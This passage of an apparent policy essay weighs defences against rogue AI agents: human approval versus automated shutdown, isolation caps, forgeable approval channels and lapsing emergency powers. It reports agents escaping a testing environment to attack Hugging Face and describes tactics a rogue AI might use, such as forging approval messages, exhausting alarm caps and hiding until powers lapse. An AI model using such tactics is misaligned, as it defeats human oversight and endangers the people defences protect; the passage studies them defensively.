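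ALIGN's design partly follows this pattern. Its response escalates from dialogue with the suspect to restriction, then isolation, and finally human judgment. But ALIGN plans to reduce the human role over time. People would make the decisions in 2026 and 2027, the system would then handle known threats automatically, and by 2032 to 2035 it would run almost entirely by itself. ALIGN says each phase should establish trust before the next begins, but doesn't say how low the false positive rate would have to be.

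The Tokyo panel wanted some automatic responses to be even faster, such as shutting a system down within ten seconds when it uses an abnormal amount of computing power, which is too fast for a person to approve. The rule would also shut down the scheduling agent on its busiest night. The hospital might lose a few minutes if the shutdown is a pause that a technician can lift, but deleting the agent would put the hospital back in the situation it wanted to avoid.

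Too many alarms can also make approval meaningless, since nobody can investigate 10,000 suspects in an hour. The operator could instead cap how many agents the defense may isolate before it needs permission. On a network of a million agents, a cap of 100 an hour would stop a faulty detector from isolating every copy of a popular agent at once. A person would need to make only one decision, and could use the sudden burst of alarms as evidence. However, an attacker could provoke enough false alarms to use up the cap and then release the real rogue. A real outbreak could also exceed the cap while the person was deciding.

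Approval also requires a channel that the rogue AI can't control. In one run of Robot Insurgency, players pointed out that a rogue AI would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications. It could then forge a message approving the deletion of the hospital's agents or telling the defense to stand down. The second possibility is the weakness Vermeer saw in a kill switch. A person in the same building with a physical control would be harder to impersonate, but could protect only that building.

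When the first safe step is unavailable, for example because the rogue AI is already on thousands of machines that nobody can disconnect, there is too little time for people to approve each response. They can only approve general rules in advance, like the rules of engagement that players in the exercise asked for. Such rules are useful, but like a detector's training data, they cover only the situations that someone foresaw. If nobody thought of the surgeon's illness, the rules may authorize the wrong response to it.

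### Wrongful harm during an emergency and after it

Vermeer's reason for leaving out the kill switch is also a reason to accept wrongful harm in general. If a rogue AI is about to kill a great many people, stopping it could justify losing some legitimate agents, or even every computer in a region. The cost threshold supports this as long as the danger is real and the action has a good chance of stopping it, because a defense that destroys legitimate systems and leaves the rogue AI running makes the emergency worse.

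Defensive measures can also wrongly harm defenders. In 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bomey and Sabin report that when Hugging Face tried to use US models to assess the attack, the models' safeguards interfered, so it used a Chinese model instead. Safeguards meant to prevent cyberattacks had hindered a victim's response to one. Emergency plans should therefore protect the tools that investigators, hospitals and repair crews will need, even if those plans allow other mistakes.

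The other worry is that emergency powers may outlast the emergency. This could happen even without bad intentions, because the end of an outbreak would be hard to recognize. In the earlier example of a million agents, the detector raised 10,098 alarms when 100 agents were rogue. If the defense removed all 100, the detector would still raise about 10,000 alarms in the next round, all of them false. An official who watched only the number of alarms would see almost no change and might keep the emergency rules indefinitely. Counting confirmed rogues would be a much better measure, but it requires people to investigate at least a sample of the alarms.

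A defense may also take on new tasks. ALIGN's final phase would watch for ethical deviation and for catastrophic actions by humans as well as AI. Stopping a catastrophe is a good aim whoever causes it, but a system that people accepted as protection against runaway software would then also judge human conduct, and its false alarms would implicate people.

Governments could make emergency powers lapse after a fixed period unless an independent body renewed them. Officials would then have to show that the threat remained. However, a rogue agent that knew the deadline might hide until it passed. The time limit also works only for defenses that people can switch off, since digital vermin without a working kill switch would keep running after the powers had lapsed.
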